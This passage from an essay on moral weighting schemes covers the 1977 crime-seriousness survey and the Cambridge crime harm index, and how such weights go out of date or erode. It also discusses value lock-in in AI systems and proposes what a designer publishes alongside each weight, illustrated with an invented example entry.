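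A scheme with one score per option also can't record the view that an act is both necessary and wrong. Some 89 people, about 9%, said both that the train should be switched and that switching it was impermissible. They may have felt that saving four lives was necessary but still wronged the fifth miner.

Crime surveys are even further removed from machines, because their questions are about robbers, parents and spouses. A weight of 1.5 for a shove measures how seriously Americans in 1977 took one person shoving another, not how seriously they would take a warehouse robot that a company had programmed to shove people out of its way.

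### Weights that go out of date

The 1977 list also contains acts that many Americans no longer regard as crimes. Two people willingly engaging in a homosexual act scored 1.3, and smoking marijuana scored 1.4, just below the shove. Smuggling marijuana for resale scored 10.5, slightly more than putting someone in hospital with a lead pipe. A program that still added up these scores would give 20 consensual homosexual acts a higher total (26.0) than shooting a person who then needed hospital care (24.8).

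Some of these entries were included because of the law rather than strong public feeling, since every item had to be illegal in at least one state. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against homosexual acts in 2003, and many states now license marijuana shops. But laws can also become stricter. Performing an illegal abortion scored 8.6 when a Supreme Court ruling protected most abortions. The court overturned that ruling in 2022 and several states then banned the procedure, so a designer who had deleted the item as obsolete would have had to reconsider. The Bureau of Justice Statistics cautioned that the seriousness of a crime can change, and mentioned that the rape of an adult woman had recently ceased to be a capital offence.

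Indices based on sentencing can be updated when sentencing guidelines change. According to *What is the crime harm index?* (2023), Eleanor Neyroud updated the Cambridge index in May 2023 because the Sentencing Council had revised its guidelines for burglary. The revision did not change how much a burglary hurt its victims. Comparisons between years before and after such a change therefore need to use the same set of weights for both, or the trend will partly reflect the council's decisions.

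The same update added non-fatal strangulation as a new offence. English prosecutors had often had to treat it as common assault, which has a weight of one day. The new offence had no guideline yet, only maximum penalties of 12 months in a magistrates' court and five years in a higher one. Used as weights, those maximums would give 365 or 1,825 days, and the larger figure equals the index's weight for rape. Strangling is common in violence between partners, so for years the index probably undercounted one of the more frightening things a husband can do to his wife. The arithmetic was correct, but the index depended on Parliament to recognise the harm first.

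### Too hard to change, or too easy

Values are locked in when they persist because a system or institution makes them hard to change. The philosopher William MacAskill argued against lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A society's values depend partly on chance, and MacAskill thinks even the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Every past society had serious moral blind spots, so ours probably has some too. Advanced AI could make values last far longer than laws or empires have, because software can copy itself exactly and doesn't age. If a government or company gave such systems fixed values and lasting control, people might be unable to correct the mistakes in those values. MacAskill concludes that we should keep our options open until we understand more.

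A table of weights for violence can become hard to change for ordinary reasons. Police forces want figures they can compare with last year's. Other developers copy a table because it is already available, and train models on its output. People may then learn from those models how serious a slap is and give the same answer in the next survey, which would appear to confirm the table. If a developer had built the 1977 list into widely used software, its entry for homosexual acts could well have stayed in use after the laws behind it had gone.

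The main reply is that values have kept changing. Acceptance of partner violence fell in most of the countries surveyed, despite laws, customs and official statistics that might have preserved it. This record is less reassuring about systems that could enforce a rule without the police officers, judges and neighbours who in the past changed their minds about it.

Weights that are easy to revise carry the opposite danger. Suppose a police force records 1,000 assaults in one year and 1,500 in the next, each with a weight of 20. The total rises from 20,000 to 30,000. If the government cuts the weight to 13, the second year's total becomes 19,500, and it can announce that harm has fallen. Weights can also erode without anyone planning it. Ten reviews that each lower a weight by 10% leave it at about 35% of its original value. The Israeli army loosened its limits on civilian deaths immediately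 after an attack, when the pressure to do so was greatest.

The Model Spec has a small example of a rule becoming weaker. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it an evolving document, with a process for changing individual parts. In the October revision, OpenAI moved a principle about controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to the level that users can. thezvi regretted the move but reported an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference. OpenAI publishes the text and a list of changes, so outsiders could at least notice the move and argue about it.

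MacAskill recognises that preventing lock-in may require locking something in, such as the institutions that allow people to argue and change course. A scheme for rating violence could likewise make some parts harder to change than others. Ordinary weights could change at every review. Changing the minimum weight for a victim's injury, or the right to appeal, could require a large majority and a delay of a year or more, so that no one can remove either in the week after an attack.

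### What to publish with each weight

These problems suggest what a designer should publish. The entry below is invented, but it uses the ten ratings of a slap from earlier.

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Act | A husband slaps his wife, leaving a bruise |
| Measure | Seriousness, with the theft of a bicycle at 10 |
| Raters | Ten adults, with how the designer found them and who refused |
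| Date | March 2026 |
| Spread | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Rule | Median, which gives 2; the mean would give 21.2 |
| Floor | No less than the same slap by a stranger, which scores 12 |
| Weight in use | 12 |
| Permitted use | Ranking human conduct, not adding up or guiding a robot |
| Appeal | An independent panel, open to anyone the weight affects |
| Next review | By September 2028 |

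The floor puts the slap above the bicycle theft here, and a reader can see that the median alone would have put it below. Readers who reject the floor know exactly what to challenge, as do those who think, correctly, that ten people are too few.

A designer can use survey data to set the review date. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If attitudes move by 1.3 points a year, the change will exceed that margin after about two and a half years, and the age of the answers will then be a larger source of error than sampling. Frazier's two-year term is close to this. For acts on which opinion hardly changes, such as murder, a designer could wait much longer. When a review changes a weight, the designer should publish results under both the old and new tables for a few years. This would have exposed the government that cut its weight for assault from 20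 to 13.

An appeals process has to handle two kinds of complaint. The woman in the town might say that the software misclassified her call, for instance by recording a beating as an argument. A supervisor can correct that the same night. Or she might say that the software classified the call correctly but that 2 is the wrong weight for what her husband did. That complaint should go to people who can change the table, and they should not simply be the neighbours who set it. To make either complaint, she has to know that her call was given a weight. A caller who waits an hour for the police will usually assume that they were busy, so the force would need to tell her that a program had ranked her call below a stolen motorbike.
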